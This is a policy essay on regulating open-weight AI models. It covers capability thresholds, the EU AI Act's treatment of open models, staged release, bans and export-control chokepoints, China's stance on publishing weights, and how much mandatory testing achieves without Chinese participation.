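| White House framework | Closed American models with leading cyber capabilities | Every open-weight model, at least at first |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million | A developer like Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025 |
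| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless regulators add others | Kimi K2.5, at about 6 × 10^24 on Epoch's estimate |

A revenue threshold works particularly poorly for open models because their developers give away what closed developers sell. Thresholds based on training computation also become less accurate as training gets more efficient. K2.5, for example, scored nearly as high as GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Regulators could instead give every large model a short set of screening tests and reserve the full evaluation for those that score above a set level. This would cost more than counting training operations, but it would measure the capability people worry about.

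### How the EU AI Act treats open models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already applies stricter rules to more powerful open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It still has to have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify.

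The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add models trained with less computation if they have a comparable impact. Whether or not it publishes the weights, the developer must then evaluate the model, try to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

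The different treatment is reasonable. Publishing a model gives other companies some of the information that the documentation would have contained, so the public loses little if the developer is exempt from the paperwork. But publishing it doesn't make the model less able to help with a cyberattack. According to the Act's preamble, developers should also notify regulators early about models they plan to publish, because the rules may be harder to enforce after release.

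The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, during the American dispute, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights open questions*. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to withdraw a model from the market or recall it. Either step would end European access to a closed model, but for an open model it could stop only official downloads and hosting, not the use of copies already on private machines. Europe's rules can therefore do little to protect people from a dangerous open model unless the developer does the evaluation before publishing it.

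### Publishing later, or in stages

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab, the American start-up that released Inkling, proposes a compromise. According to SmarterX, a developer would first offer a model through a monitored interface and move towards publishing the weights only as the evidence supported it. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019.

Staged release allows both closed and open models but delays the open ones. The delay gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer sell access for a while without competition from other hosts. But the early stages can't test the main risk of the final one, which is that people can alter the model and run it without monitoring. If nobody does serious harm through a monitored interface, that may only show that the monitoring works. The developer still has to test an altered copy before publishing the weights.

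Researchers could get some of the benefits of open weights from smaller models. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a law requiring leading laboratories to publish small versions of their closed models after a set delay. Outside researchers could look for faults in a small model and apply what they learned to the large one, since findings often carry over between sizes. This would help safety research at a modest cost to the laboratories. A small model would be of little use to a company that wants to run a strong model on its own servers, and some dangerous abilities may appear only in the full-sized version.

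### Limits on particular models

A government can also restrict some models but not others, the "model-by-model approach" that Just Security recommends. The House chairmen's proposal for agencies and contractors is a narrow example. It makes sense for a defence network to avoid software that nobody can fully inspect. Contractors are harder to cover, because a company with one small federal contract might have to remove Chinese models from all its products.

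A model's nationality also becomes hard to define once people build on it. The Atlantic Council asks what a ban on Chinese models would mean for one that an American start-up had improved, or for a version hosted in Europe. Rakuten AI 3.0, released in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the Japanese government, uses DeepSeek V3 as its base. People discovered this by reading its configuration files, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. A rule against Chinese models would have to cover these allies' models or leave an obvious way around it.

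Rules based on test results would avoid this problem. MacCarthy thinks mandatory reviews must come with the power to ban any dangerous model that fails, whether it is open or closed and whatever country it comes from. Amodei's proposal did not settle that question.

### What a ban or an export control can reach

Few people propose banning open weights in general. Senator Josh Hawley came close to proposing a ban on Chinese models in January 2025, when he introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what such a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. Whether a ban on a model would work depends largely on how many people already have its weights.

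The June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was easy to enforce because the company ran the models on servers it controlled. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, an unpublished letter was enough. The same letter could not have stopped people from running a model already downloaded to a million private computers.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work against open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The main places where a government could act are these:

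| Where the government acts | What it can do | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Limit sales and rentals of powerful chips | Developers that already have enough chips or use them more efficiently |
| Before publication | Make its own developers test or withhold a model | Developers in other countries |
| Sites that offer the file | Order them to remove it | Foreign sites, and direct copying between users |
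| Cloud companies | Forbid them to run it | Foreign clouds and private hardware |
| Organisations that use it | Inspect and fine them | Criminals, and anyone outside the country |

MacCarthy relies on the third and fourth rows. He argues that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which an American ban could reach. He notes that governments forbid child sexual abuse material and stolen credit cards even though determined criminals still find them.

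His argument is strongest for the largest models. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, too much to fit in the memory of a dozen of the Nvidia chips Revolut uses. A lone criminal would probably have to rent that hardware, which would give the cloud company a chance to notice. A ban would have much less effect on a small model that runs on a laptop, and people can distil a large model's abilities into a small one.

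The comparison with other banned goods also depends on what the government is trying to prevent. A ban that kept 99% of people from using a dangerous model would work very well against common fraud, but it might fail completely against biological attacks, where a single user could be enough. It would still deter some unskilled attackers, who gain most from AI's help, but finding an illegal file is much easier than doing the laboratory work for an attack.

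Meanwhile, legitimate users would obey the rules. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that regulators target "conduct, not code", as America eventually did with strong encryption after the disputes of the 1990s. Punishing conduct works well when the police can catch the offender and the damage is limited. It helps less against an attack that kills thousands of people before anyone finds out who was responsible.

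Requiring a licence for each foreign download would be close to a ban. Just Security points out that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. The requirement would also do nothing about misuse at home. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It blames trade barriers against Chinese electric cars for higher prices in the United States.

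Lawmakers responded to OpenAI's July break-in with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power would have been useful against OpenAI's agents because they ran on the company's systems. It would work on open-weight models only where someone under American control was running them.

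Controls on closed models can also push customers towards open ones. At the G7 summit in June, Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana then advertised a model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Every order like the one in June gives foreign organisations another reason to download open-weight models, which no government can switch off, and the strongest of these models are usually Chinese.

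### China's policy on publishing weights

Chinese leaders praise open models while preparing to control the most powerful ones. Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 by urging countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* treats the speech as the point when China's lead in open models became explicit state policy. The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai.

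China has commercial and diplomatic reasons for releasing open-weight models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the practice to how Huawei built telephone networks abroad. Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the technology around them, so that customers who adopted a free model come to depend on that technology. The comparison is imperfect, because a country can run Chinese weights on another supplier's servers far more easily than it can replace a telephone network.

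Other Chinese authorities have been more cautious than Xi. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the national standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. The commerce ministry's draft export controls of October 2026 go further for the largest and highest-ranked models. China has no general limit on publishing weights, but it is building the means to restrict its best models. China could use them for safety or to keep strong models from foreign competitors, and outsiders may find it hard to tell why it refused a particular release.

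### Whether mandatory testing can work without China

The hardest objection to answer is that mandatory testing works only if developers in every major country take part. If only American and European developers had to pass tests, a laboratory in Hangzhou might release a model as dangerous as one that had failed in California a few months earlier.

The earlier example can show how much partial participation achieves if only some of the ten developers have to pass the shared test. Each developer still has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging its dangerous model safe, and the test has the same 5% error rate.

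| Developers that have to pass the test | Chance that someone publishes a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 9 | 7% |
| All 10 | 2% |

Testing half the developers is worthwhile because it removes nearly half of the risk. But most of the remaining risk comes from the untested half, so a more accurate test would hardly help. The benefit could also be smaller than this if the developers that avoid testing are the careless ones, or if the rule leads users and investors to favour untested models.

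MacCarthy wants the United States to require every model sold or used there to pass the same tests, using access to its market to bring in foreign developers. Chinese developers that sell access to their models, such as Z.ai, which offers its models through Amazon's cloud, would have a good reason to cooperate. The requirement would have less influence on a developer that publishes weights mainly to gain users in Asia and Africa. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign companies and users, so he also wants an agreement with China on narrow, technical dangers such as biological weapons. The two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online fraud.

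Hedlin thinks America would negotiate better if it had frontier open models of its own. Otherwise, any limit on open weights would fall almost entirely on Chinese companies, and Beijing could dismiss it as an attempt to hold China back. If both countries published such models, both would give something up under a limit. If he is right, public money for American open models, the most permissive policy, could make it easier to agree on testing them, one of the strictest. In the meantime, though, the money would add to the number of capable models in circulation.

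China may also want some limits for its own sake. A biological attack carried out with help from a Chinese model could kill people in China, and China's draft export controls are already based on the idea that the state should be able to stop the release of a very capable model. The two countries could agree on a few dangerous tasks, have each government test its own developers' models on them, and withhold the weights of any model that succeeded. They wouldn't need to share their models or agree about free speech.

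Such an agreement would be easier to check for open models than for closed ones. Neither country can see what the other's laboratories keep on private servers, but anyone can download a published model and repeat the tests without China's permission, as British and American evaluators did with Kimi K3. If evaluators found that a published model was dangerous, they couldn't recall it, but they could warn defenders within weeks and challenge Beijing over it before the next release.
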